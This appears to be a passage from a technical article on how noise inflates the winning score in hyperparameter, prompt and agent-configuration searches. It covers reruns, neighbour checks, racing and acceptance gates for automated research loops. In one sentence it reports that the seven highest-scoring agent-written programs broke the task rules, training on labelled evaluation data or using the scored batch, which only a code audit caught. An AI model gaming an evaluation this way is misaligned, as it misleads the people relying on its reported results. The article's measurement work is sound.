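Most of the maps were fairly smooth. Neighbouring configurations tended to have similar scores, and there was usually one main peak, with only small, shallow local peaks elsewhere. The surface also became flatter towards the best configurations, as a parabola does near its top. Searches over network designs were an exception, with many more local peaks.

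The study has two gaps that matter for the sweep. It included no transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and its grid can miss spikes narrower than the grid step. Huang and Li think such spikes are unlikely because the rest of the surface is smooth, but they are inferring this from the points they tested.

They also found that training on a tenth of the data usually produced a similar map, with a median rank correlation to the full map above 0.85 for most models. An engineer who doubts that the sweep is smooth could therefore run a denser one on less data to save compute, although in some cases the map from less data was badly misleading.

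*ExaTune* (Dick and Lonsway, 2026) scored every point on eight grids, 285,080 configurations in all. Its ruggedness index divides the average variance in score among a configuration and its neighbours by the variance in score across the whole grid, so 0 is smooth and 1 is close to random. Six of the eight grids were below 0.25. The highest value was 0.46, for a nearest-neighbour classifier on a wine data set.

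The hardest case for the neighbour check is XGBoost on a data set about diabetes in pregnancy. Fewer than 0.1% of its 4,862 configurations scored within 5% of the best, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst scores. Dick and Lonsway describe the best configuration as sitting on a narrow ridge beside an "instability cliff".

It could also be an outlier. The map has one cross-validated score for each configuration, so its "global optimum" is the highest of 4,862 noisy scores, and a configuration that scored highest by chance would look just like a narrow ridge. Random search and three other methods, with 100 trials each, came within 0.001 to 0.002 of the best score on average across seven of the maps. Missing the top configuration usually lowered the score very little, and the real loss may be even smaller because the top score is likely to be too high.

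The loss of language models also seems to change smoothly, at least with the most important settings. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models, mostly with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, across grids of learning rate and batch size. The loss was bowl-shaped in both settings, with a plateau around the best point. Neighboring learning rates differed by a factor of 1.41, a coarser spacing than in the engineer's sweep.

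*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested how many points are needed to fit a parabola to a learning-rate sweep. With five points, the estimated best learning rate was off by at most 4.1%, and in that worst case the estimated best loss was off by only 0.04%. The loss error was much smaller because, near the optimum, loss changes with the square of the error in the learning rate. These figures apply to sweeps where the parabola explained more than 99% of the variation, which a sweep as noisy as the engineer's would not achieve.

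*Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that looks more like the engineer's problem, a search over six learning rates from 0.0006 to 0.006 with four random starts for each. The learning rates fell into a clear stable range and a clear unstable one. Within the stable range, the differences between learning rates were about as large as the differences between repeats. The best-scoring rate in such a range is therefore largely a matter of luck, and choosing another rate from it would make little difference.

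### Where training breaks down

Scores can stop changing smoothly at the edge of the stable range of learning rates. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss. If the learning rate is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss diverges, meaning it grows without limit.

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps this edge for a network with 16 hidden units and 272 parameters. Sohl-Dickstein gave each of the network's two layers its own learning rate, trained the network at every point of a fine grid, and coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, by a factor of two each time. New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude, which is what makes a boundary fractal. The same happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one that trained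 on small random batches of examples.

Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, reproduced the effect with a single parameter x. For the loss x², training diverges at every learning rate above 1 and at none below, so the boundary is one point. Liu added a ripple:

loss = x² + ε cos(2πx/λ)

The curvature of this loss is 2 − (4π²ε/λ²) cos(2πx/λ). It becomes negative in places once ε/λ² exceeds 1/(2π²) (about 0.05), and the simulated boundaries turned fractal near that value. On a rippled loss, a tiny change in the learning rate moves the parameter to a point with quite a different slope, so the next step differs more, and the two training runs soon follow unrelated paths.

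*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) extended the experiment to a transformer with 95,973 parameters that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. One learning rate applied to the attention layers, which let the model relate characters to one another, and a second applied to everything else. The stable region had a chaotic border, whose fractal dimension ranged from 1.54 to 1.98 in different places, where 1 is an ordinary line and 2 is a filled area. Where the dimension was close to 2, converging and diverging runs were mixed together almost everywhere in the magnified map.

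This matters in practice because the best settings are typically near the edge, as Sohl-Dickstein notes. Work on larger models supports him. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for each model variant was the largest one that avoided sudden, unrecoverable jumps in the loss. In the sweeps for *CWM* (2025), a coding model, the range of near-best learning rates and batch sizes was wide, but performance fell quickly outside it.

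Even so, the fractal experiments are weak evidence against the neighbour check. Their networks, with 272 and 96,000 parameters, are tiny next to the models in the study by Li and colleagues, let alone current commercial ones. Both experiments also found the roughness at the boundary, which does not show that the interior is rough. Sohl-Dickstein observed roughness only there, and adds that parts of the boundary will not be fractal, for example where the first layer's learning rate is so small that only the last layer trains.

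The most important limitation is that both maps kept the starting weights fixed, and Torkamandi's transformer also saw the same data every time. Each map therefore shows results for one seed, whereas the checks concern the expected score, an average over seeds. If a new seed shifts the boundary slightly, a learning rate near it will work with some seeds and fail with others, and averaging will smooth the jagged boundaries into a gradual decline. None of these studies tested this, but it is the expected result. The fine detail would then look like run-to-run noise to the engineer.

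*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) also warns that a network's final error can be enormously sensitive to small changes in a hyperparameter. It recommends a grid fine enough to capture "meaningful macro-effects" but not so fine that the search optimises "chaotic micro-effects".

### A good setting beside a cliff

Suppose the winning learning rate is 0.0028 and training fails above 0.0030. The engineer draws six neighbours between 0.0025 and 0.0031. One of them is above 0.0030 and scores 50, while the other five average 81.8. The failed run pulls the average of all six down to 76.5 and produces most of the winner's lead over that average. The lead is 5.7 standard errors, so it looks far too large to be luck.

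Sorting the neighbours by learning rate helps distinguish an outlier from a real peak beside a cliff. An outlier has ordinary scores on both sides, while a real peak beside a cliff has low scores on one side and scores nearly as high as its own on the safe side. Here the five safe neighbours average 81.8, about two points below the winner, so the cliff is real but the winner's score is still too high. If they had averaged 83.7, the winner's score would have been about right, and the engineer would only have to decide whether to use a setting so close to the cliff.

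Whether to move down one grid step, from 0.0028 to 0.0022, depends on how often training fails at the higher rate. If the score rises by 2 points per factor of ten, the step down lowers it by about 0.2 points. A failed run loses more than 30 points, so a 1% chance of failure lowers the expected score by more than 0.3. The lower rate is better if it removes even that much risk. A handful of successful runs cannot show that the risk is absent, because a setting that fails one time in three still has a 9% chance of completing six runs without a failure. The calculation changes for someone who can spot a failed run and start again, since they lose only the compute.

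The learning rate at which training becomes unstable can also change with model size. In the fine-tuning sweeps of *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), every unstable run used the highest learning rate, and larger models became unstable first. A rate just below the point of instability on a small model may therefore fail on a larger one.

### A peak too narrow to hit again

Now suppose there is no cliff and the winner sits on a real spike, where the expected score is 84.0 within about 1% of the winning learning rate and 81.8 everywhere else nearby. The spike is 0.01 wide on the log₁₀ scale, and the rates in the sweep are 0.10 apart. Even if such a spike exists at a random position, the sweep has a one in ten chance of hitting it. Noise alone gives a top score of 84.0 or more in about 17% of sweeps even if all 30 rates have an expected score of only 81.0, and more often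 if some of them are at 81.8. Noise is therefore the better explanation unless such spikes are common.

A real spike might still be a poor choice, because the best learning rate moves when anything else changes. Li and colleagues found that it is proportional to

N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the data multiplies the best learning rate by 1.24, or 0.09 on the log₁₀ scale. Doubling the size of the model multiplies it by 0.61. If the spike moved by anything like this much, the old setting would miss it completely, and the model would score around 81.8. On the broad parabola assumed earlier for the sweep, being 0.09 away from the peak costs about 0.01 points. For anyone who will retrain on new data, the neighbours' average is therefore the better forecast whether or not the spike is real.

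Some search methods deliberately look for plateaus. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives an algorithm for finding the setting with the best worst-case score when the setting is changed by a limited amount. *Stable Bayesian Optimisation via Direct Stability Quantification* (2019) steers the search away from regions where the score changes steeply, partly to avoid the false peaks that a small test set can create.

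There is less evidence that plateaus give better models. The 2018 paper says that one might expect wide peaks to generalise better than narrow ones, but leaves the question for further work. Dick and Lonsway consider a configuration on a narrow ridge less reliable than one in a broad basin with the same validation score, but they present this as an implication of their maps, not a measurement. The argument also doesn't apply to an engineer who will deploy the model from the winning run, since no second run has to reach the peak.

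### Settings without a distance

Prompts, types of training algorithm and agent scaffolds lack the order and natural scale that learning rates have, so there is no obvious way to pick neighbours, set a Lipschitz limit or choose the length scale of a Gaussian process.

One substitute is the Hamming distance, which Huang and Li used for categorical settings. It counts how many of these settings differ between two configurations. The smallest possible change has distance 1, so the neighbour check must allow for the largest effect that one change can have. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the option that selects an agent's strategy moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points. With an allowance that large, the check would never identify an outlier. Noise explains some of the 26.7 points, since one agent scored 73.3 and then 86.7 when the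 researchers reran it with nothing changed.

Ordering the categories doesn't help unless the order means something. Dick and Lonsway ordered theirs alphabetically. Their most rugged map was one that included categories, so some of its ruggedness may come from the alphabetical ordering.

The size of a scaffold's effect is hard to guess in advance. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds with three other models on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. Even that small share corresponds to a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points between scaffolds, because the variance of a single pass-or-fail result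 can be as high as 0.25. One of the three models also scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

Configurations with similar total scores can also behave differently. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. One harmless scaffold change is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless too.

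In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) constructed a distance between prompts by using a model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is close to 0 for prompts with nearly the same meaning. Zhu and colleagues then measured half the average squared gap in accuracy between prompts at each distance, the same quantity used to separate noise from real differences in a Gaussian process. In their fitted model, the correlation between two prompts at distance d is exp(−d/a), where a is a constant for each task.

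| Task | Prompts | a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Distance at which correlation is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.009 |
| Using apps as an agent | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.034 |

The last column follows from the formula. Scores at adjacent learning rates in the earlier Gaussian process example had a correlation of 0.95. For two prompts' scores to be as strongly correlated, the prompts would have to be within 0.009 of each other on the first two tasks and within 0.034 on the third. Prompts that close are probably light paraphrases of each other. An engineer with a winning prompt could write six light paraphrases of it and compare their average score with the winner's.

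The correlations are rough, and the prompts are not a random sample, since they all came from the searches' own lists of top performers. An embedding may also miss changes that matter. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which changing only a prompt's formatting, which hardly alters its meaning, made a large difference to accuracy. If paraphrases score much lower than the original, the original's high score may have been luck, or the exact wording may matter.

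Smoothness is an even worse assumption when the configurations are whole programs. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) describes the score surfaces as rugged, with many local peaks of similar height. An agent that edits code to improve a score is searching such a surface, so a low score from a similar-looking program is only weak evidence that the winner's score was noise.

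Shrinking the winner's score towards the average still works, because it doesn't require a measure of distance between options. A Gaussian process does the same thing if every pair of options is equally correlated. When a search mixes categories with numbers, the engineer can also pool runs within each category. Suppose the 30 runs had covered two training algorithms at the same 15 learning rates. Run-to-run noise would give the difference between the two algorithms' averages a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/15), or 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 points for the difference between two single runs. The engineer could instead fit a curve of score against learning rate for each algorithm and compare the peaks. That comparison would be noisier, but fairer to an algorithm that works well only over a narrow range of learning rates.

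## Re-running the winner and scoring it on new data

Re-running the winning configuration doesn't require a way to measure distance between configurations or any assumption about the shape of the scores, so it works as well for a prompt or an agent scaffold as for a learning rate. How informative it is depends on what changes between the two runs.

| What the engineer does | Luck this replaces | Luck that remains |
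|---|---|---|
| Scores the same trained model on new questions | The model's luck with the old questions | The luck of its training |
| Trains with a new seed, scores on the same questions | The luck of the first training run | Any advantage the old questions give this configuration |
| Trains with a new seed, scores on new questions | Both | None from the search |

The score on new seeds and new questions also depends on luck. But that luck did not affect which configuration was chosen as the winner, so it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

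An engineer who will retrain the model every month needs the configuration's expected score, which requires runs with new seeds. If the engineer will instead deploy the exact model that scored 84.0, testing it on new questions is enough, because any gain from a lucky training run stays with that model. Suppose a tenth of the answers change at random between two training runs. These changes would account for about a third of the run-to-run variance in the learning-rate sweep. On average, about 0.7 points of the winner's 2.0-point overstatement would then disappear on new questions, and the other 1.3 would stay with that model.

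Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the gain from keeping a lucky result. In their flight-delay experiments, they picked the best of three agent-written programs by its score on the data the agents had used, then scored it on the hidden flights. Its median AUC was 0.0081 higher than a single attempt's. With ten attempts, the gain was 0.0136. These gains are real because a finished program scores almost the same every time someone retrains it.

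Scoring on new data can miss programs that break the task's rules. The seven highest-scoring programs had all done so, either by training on labelled evaluation data or by computing features from the batch they were scoring. They scored just as well on the hidden flights, and only an audit of the code found the violations. Results also depend on the kind of new data. On flights from the following year, the rule-abiding programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code.

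### Leaving out the winning run

Suppose the engineer reruns the winning learning rate four times with new seeds on the same questions. The average of the four new scores has a standard error of 1.2/√4 = 0.6 points and no bias from the sweep. Including the original run would bias the average upward, because that run was selected for its high score. It overstates the true score by 2.0 points on average and the reruns by zero, so the average of all five would be 2.0/5 = 0.4 points too high. With nine reruns, the bias would still be 0.2 points.

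The engineer can include the first run without this bias by shrinking the five-run average towards the sweep average. Averaging five runs reduces the noise variance to 1.44/5 = 0.29 and raises the reliability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.29) = 0.69. If the four reruns average 82.0, all five runs average 82.4, and the shrunken estimate is 81.0 + 0.69 × 1.4 = 82.0, which matches the average of the reruns alone. Leaving out the first run is safer because it doesn't rely on a rough estimate of how much the learning rates really differ.

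As with neighbours, the engineer should fix the number of reruns in advance, since stopping when the average looks good selects for luck again. A failed run should also count unless its cause lies outside the configuration, such as a broken machine. Discarding other failures as technical problems could hide a real weakness in the configuration.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Reruns can also show whether one configuration is better than another. If each of two configurations gets n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the run-to-run noise. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below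 its centre. Setting Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

runs per configuration. With noise of 1.2 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 2 × 1.44 × 7.84 = 22.6, so 23 runs of each. Detecting a 2-point difference takes a quarter as many, or 6.

Bjarnason and colleagues made the same calculation for their coding agents, using the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured. The table adds a row for the sweep.

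| Run-to-run noise (points) | Runs to detect 1 point | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (lowest agent) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 (learning rates) | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| 1.5 (median agent) | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 (highest agent) | 51 | 13 | 3 |

The very small run counts are optimistic because the size of the noise can't be estimated from a single run. If the engineer has to estimate σ from the same runs, each configuration needs about one more run. A stricter test also requires more runs, and at the 1% level the median agent needs 53 to show a 1-point gain.

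According to the formula, with one run each you can detect only differences of about four times the noise, or 4.8 points in the sweep. The usual handful of runs can also be unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker of two combinations of agent and model came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling two agents apart on the same model would have taken about 39 runs of each agent on one model and 113 on another. Those numbers are probably too low, because the researchers calculated them from the widest gaps they had seen. They recommend choosing the number of runs based on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

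More runs on the same questions show which configuration is better on those questions, but showing that one finished model is better than another on similar questions takes more questions. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, the formula for paired comparisons implies that detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,000 new questions, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 7,800.

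### Rerunning the top few

Rerunning only the winner corrects its score but cannot find a better configuration. To improve the choice as well, the engineer can work in four steps:

1. Set aside a final set of questions before the sweep.
2. Take the five learning rates that scored highest in the sweep and run each four more times with new seeds.
3. Choose the rate with the highest average over its four new runs.
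4. Run the chosen rate again and score it on the final questions, once.

With real differences of 0.8 points and noise of 1.2, the rate chosen after the reruns has an expected score about 1.2 points above the sweep average. The winner of the sweep alone leads by 0.9, and the truly best of the 30 rates leads by 1.6. The procedure takes 50 runs before the final step. Using those 50 runs to try 50 rates once each, or ten rates five times each, gave a lead of only 1.0. The procedure does better because the sweep is good enough to discard poor rates, so only the rates that could still be the best are rerun.

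Step 4 is necessary because step 3 picks a maximum again, so the chosen rate's average over its four new runs is still about half a point too high. That is much less than 2.0 points, but enough to mislead someone who publishes it. The final score is also noisy. One new run on 1,000 new questions has a standard error of 1.7 points, and four new runs on those questions reduce it to 1.3. The final questions can be used only once, because they become validation data if the engineer tries another rate after a disappointing score. Hu and Tang's 64-question audit of self-rewriting models was a small version of this step.

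### Racing

Racing applies the same idea in more stages. The engineer runs all 30 rates once, the best ten once more, and the best three of those another three times each. The three finalists then have five runs each, and the total is 30 + 10 + 9 = 49 runs instead of the 150 needed to run every rate five times. But an unlucky first run can eliminate a good configuration. In the sweep, the truly best rate would survive the first cut about four times in five, and when it is eliminated, a rate nearly as good usually survives.

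*TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) uses successive halving, a form of racing, to tune databases and web servers on rented cloud machines. Every configuration starts on one machine. Promising ones move on to a few more and eventually to ten, while the rest drop out.

They had first shown why one machine is not enough. They tuned the PostgreSQL database 30 times, each time on a different but identically specified machine, and installed each winning configuration on ten new machines. Thirteen of the 30 winners were unstable, and some lost more than 70% of their speed on some machines. PostgreSQL was choosing between two ways of running a query. It predicted that they would be almost equally fast, but one took about a hundred times longer, and a small difference between machines could change which one it chose.

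TUNA therefore also measures how much the results differ. If the gap between a configuration's best and worst results exceeds 30% of their average, TUNA treats the configuration as unstable and halves its score. For stable configurations, it uses the worst result, after correcting for machine noise, instead of the average. On an internal Microsoft workload, the settings it found gave 46.8% lower delays than settings tuned on one machine, and the delays varied less. That comparison is of the whole system, so it does not show how much racing contributed.

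When a configuration moves up, TUNA keeps its earlier results and adds new ones. In a race that ranks configurations by their average result, keeping the earlier results leaves part of the first run's luck in the finalists' scores. Ranking by the worst result mostly avoids this, because one lucky run cannot raise the minimum. But the worst of ten results is lower on average than the worst of three, so these scores are comparable only between configurations with the same number of runs.

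### Six reruns or six neighbours

Six reruns of the winner take as much compute as six runs of nearby configurations and have the same standard error, 0.49 points. They estimate the winner's own expected score, so the engineer doesn't have to assume how quickly scores change with distance from the winner. This makes reruns the better choice when the settings have no natural distance, when the winner is near the point where training breaks down, or when the engineer suspects a narrow but real peak. Reruns can also show that a configuration sometimes fails, which six neighbours might miss if the failures occur only at the winner's exact setting.

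Neighbours are better when the model will be retrained on more data, because the best setting will then probably change. Six neighbours may also show which direction improves the score. An engineer who can't decide can run three of each. However, the table of verdicts for combining the two checks is based on six neighbours, and three give a standard error of 0.69 points.

### Acceptance rules in automated research

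In an automated research loop, a program makes this decision hundreds of times. When a candidate replaces the incumbent, every later candidate builds on the replacement. Several systems from 2026 have rules to stop candidates from replacing the incumbent through a lucky score.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that improve a shared "champion" program. When a program becomes champion because of a lucky run, every later comparison uses a corrupted baseline, which the paper calls "champion pollution". If a candidate's first run beats the champion's recorded score by more than two noise standard deviations, the agents promote it at once. If it wins by less, they run it again with a second seed and promote it only if both runs beat the champion. Otherwise they discard it.

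How well this works depends on the accuracy of the champion's score. If that score is exactly right and the noise is 1.2 points, a change that makes the program one point worse passes the gate 4% of the time, compared with 20% under a rule that accepts any increase. Over 30 such changes, the gate still has a 73% chance of accepting at least one.

Suppose the champion's recorded score is 2 points too high, as the winner's is on average in the sweep. A change that makes the program one point better will then look one point worse on average, and the gate will accept it 4% of the time, compared with 66% if the champion's score were right. This is the lock-in that Hu and Tang described. The agents rerun candidates but not the champion, and a program that became champion with one very high score is especially likely to have been lucky. Rerunning each new champion once or twice, and recording only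 those new scores, would remove most of this problem.

The gate also depends on its noise estimate. The agents estimate σ from pairs of runs of the same candidate and stop updating it after five pairs. The true σ could then be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. If the estimate is half the true σ, a bar set at two estimated standard deviations is only one true standard deviation.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, accept that the search will be noisy and audit its result. A language model changes the settings of a program that trains spacecraft controllers, with one seed per experiment. When the search ends, they rerun the top few configurations on new seeds and report the new average instead of the original score. The result counts only if it beats the starting configuration by at least two standard deviations of the noise and satisfies the safety limits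 on every seed.

This removes the luck of the original runs. In the task of steering one spacecraft to meet another, the margin was about 15 standard deviations, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, the gate would reject most small gains. With noise of 1.2 points and five seeds per configuration, a real one-point improvement would pass only about 3% of the time.

The audit misses other kinds of luck. All the controllers start from the same 128 evaluation positions, so retraining with new seeds does not remove luck with those positions. The audit also excludes any rerun whose training loss is more than twice that of the original. This is meant to ignore runs that had too little computing power, but it could hide a configuration that sometimes fails to train. The gate compares the winner with the starting configuration, so it does not show which of the top few configurations is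 best.

Unlike the other systems, the audit resets each of the model's changes to its default value, one at a time, to find out which ones matter. In the same task, five changes mattered and four seemed to make no difference individually. Resetting those four together made the result worse, so Jain and Linares kept the full configuration.

*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses separate data instead of repeated runs. Its system for scientific agents keeps a new skill only if it solves the original task again and raises the score on independent validation tasks. Any increase is enough, so a useless skill can pass if its validation score happens to come out higher. The system also picks the best of several candidates before this comparison, which makes such a false pass more likely. Using separate tasks removes the effect of luck on the original task, but the validation scores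 also depend partly on chance, and the system selects on them. Zhang and colleagues measure final performance on other tasks that are not used for selection.

### A test that can stop early

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests each candidate with a series of bets. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the questions on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time only the candidate is right, and shrinks by half each time only the incumbent is right. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the stake reaches 20 before the questions run out.

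When the candidate is no better, each bet is fair or worse, so the stake cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the program checks the stake, so it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test gives more false positives than its stated rate if someone checks it after every question and stops at the first good result.

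ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate that scores higher, on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrite their own prompts. Selection used 40 questions and a separate audit used 120. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so one large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them showed no benefit in the audit. PACE made only the useful change. Both rules gained 57 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much across the five seeds that the gap could be due to chance.

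In a second experiment, the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, which made their answers partly random, and there was no large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100% of which brought no benefit, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run and stayed at the starting level. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions also stayed at that level, and it had matched PACE in the first experiment. The results therefore support paired testing in general most clearly. The main extra benefit of PACE's bets is that they used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

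PACE is weak at detecting small improvements. Even with no losses, a candidate needs eight wins for the stake to reach 20. If each of the 40 questions counts once, the candidate must therefore beat the incumbent by at least 20 points. With a milder harmful instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

A larger test does not solve this if the bets stay the same, because the stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the questions on which the two models disagree. If two models score 84% and 82% and disagree on a tenth of the questions, the better one wins 60% of the disagreements. PACE would then accept it at most about half the time, however many questions the test used. Betting a fifth of the stake instead of half would fix that, but the test would need around 1,500 questions.

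The 1-in-20 limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five on average. The test also doesn't remove an incumbent's luck with the questions. PACE reruns the incumbent for every comparison, which avoids the outdated scores of the AutoScientists gate. But it uses the same 40 questions every round, so lock-in is still possible. Hu and Tang found that stricter rules did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs, where most real gains were small. PACE's results therefore probably depend on having either one huge improvement or none.

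### Reducing noise beforehand

Noise also slows the search. In Freischuetz and colleagues' simulations, an optimiser needed 100 trials with 5% measurement noise to match what it found in 40 trials without noise. Several methods reduce noise without repeating every run.

Nagler, in *The surprising effect of reshuffling the data during hyperparameter tuning*, proposes giving every configuration its own random split into training and validation data. This makes the noise in different scores less alike, though it doesn't make any single score less noisy. With one fixed split, an odd validation set can raise the scores of a whole region of similar configurations, and the search then settles in the wrong region. With a new split for each configuration, the lucky scores are scattered, so if many good configurations lie close together, at least one of them will probably get a lucky score.

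In Nagler's theory, this can help only when real differences are small compared with the noise, because the search finds the best configurations anyway when the differences are large. The gain is largest with a single small validation set. In theory there is no gain with k-fold cross-validation, which already uses every example for validation. The results of benchmarks on ten data sets with 500 to 5,000 examples matched the theory. Those benchmarks also produced the "reshuffling" collection that Schneider and colleagues analysed.

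The finding by Viakhirev and colleagues that configurations should answer the same questions seems to conflict with reshuffling the validation split, but separate questions in their experiment left each configuration with eight instead of 64, whereas reshuffling keeps each validation set the same size. Reshuffling also means that configurations no longer share the same noise, so the winner's score is more overstated even when the choice of winner improves. Reshuffling is therefore useful only if the winner is then scored on new data.

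A finer-grained score can help more. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with bits per byte, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. The paper's signal-to-noise ratio is the spread in scores between models divided by the variation between the last checkpoints (saved versions) of one training run. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on the school mathematics test GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP.

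They then checked how often a pair of models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as the corresponding pair with a billion parameters. Across 30 benchmarks, agreement rose from 77.0% to 83.7%, which shows that bits per byte ranks models more consistently. An engineer who cares about correct answers still has to check that the configuration with the best bits per byte is also the most accurate. Hosted models also often don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate bits per byte.

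Partial credit can make single runs of coding agents more informative. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) looked for tasks on which a single attempt helps predict an agent's score on a whole benchmark of 113 tasks. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks met a reliability threshold. Scoring each attempt by the fraction of new tests that the agent's code passed raised that to 22. Conn used a small fixed set of such tasks to revise one agent's instructions, at a total cost of $27.86 for 13 evaluations. The final version cost 58% less to run than the first, which was a statistically significant difference. It also scored 5.9 points higher, but that difference was well within the noise (p = 0.33), so the test could confirm a large saving but not a moderate gain in quality.

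The choice of tasks can also reduce noise. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects of the general knowledge test MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16. This shorter test ranked small models in the same order as large ones slightly more often than the full test did. Half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so some of the noise came from bad questions. The tuner should choose subjects using other models, since picking those on which the current configurations differ most would again select for noise.

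Another source of noise is the step at which training stops. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge varied by up to 1.7 points. Google's guide warns that a trial may end on a "lucky" step that the production model will not reproduce. It suggests lowering the learning rate towards the end, using larger batches or more validation data, or averaging the model's parameters over the last steps (Polyak averaging). The guide also suggests recording each trial's best validation score during training, which means taking a maximum over noisy scores within each run as well as across runs.

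Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final checkpoint's score. For the average over all 30 benchmarks, agreement between small and large models rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging saved checkpoints requires only extra testing, but it cannot remove the effect of the random starting weights because the checkpoints all come from one training run.

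### What another run is worth

The sample-size formula gives the number of runs needed to show that a difference is real. Choosing the better of two configurations takes fewer runs, because picking the worse of two similar ones lowers the expected score only slightly. The next table assumes two learning rates with expected scores one point apart, noise of 1.2, and an engineer who picks the higher average.

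| Runs of each | Chance of picking the worse one | Average loss in expected score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 23 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Running each configuration four times removes more than half of the loss, although four runs are far too few to prove a 1-point difference. If the rates are closer together, the engineer picks the worse configuration more often but loses less each time. Whatever the true gap, the average loss is at most 0.17σ√(2/n), which is 0.14 points for four runs.

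Google's guide similarly advises against demanding complete certainty. It recommends adopting a change that beats the baseline after allowing for the noise in both, as long as the gain outweighs any added complexity. It also notes that measuring the noise sometimes takes too many resources to be worthwhile.

The cost of running enough evaluations to confirm a difference varies widely. Bjarnason and colleagues' 120 full runs of SWE-bench Verified used 25.58 billion tokens, so comparing two such agents with 36 runs each would take about 15 billion. They argue that this expense is still lower than the long-term cost of badly informed decisions. For Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task, a run on one hosted model cost between $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another at list prices, so 113 runs would cost between $9 and $210.

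A wrong choice does more harm when later work builds on it. An engineer who picks a learning rate that scores 0.3 points below the best one can correct it in the next sweep. An automated loop that accepts a harmful change carries it into every later version, and a published score may lead other people to adopt a method that does not work. However, ZayxShawn argues that a strict test like PACE is the wrong tool for loops in which real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a useless change. For those loops, ZayxShawn recommends a looser threshold or more questions.
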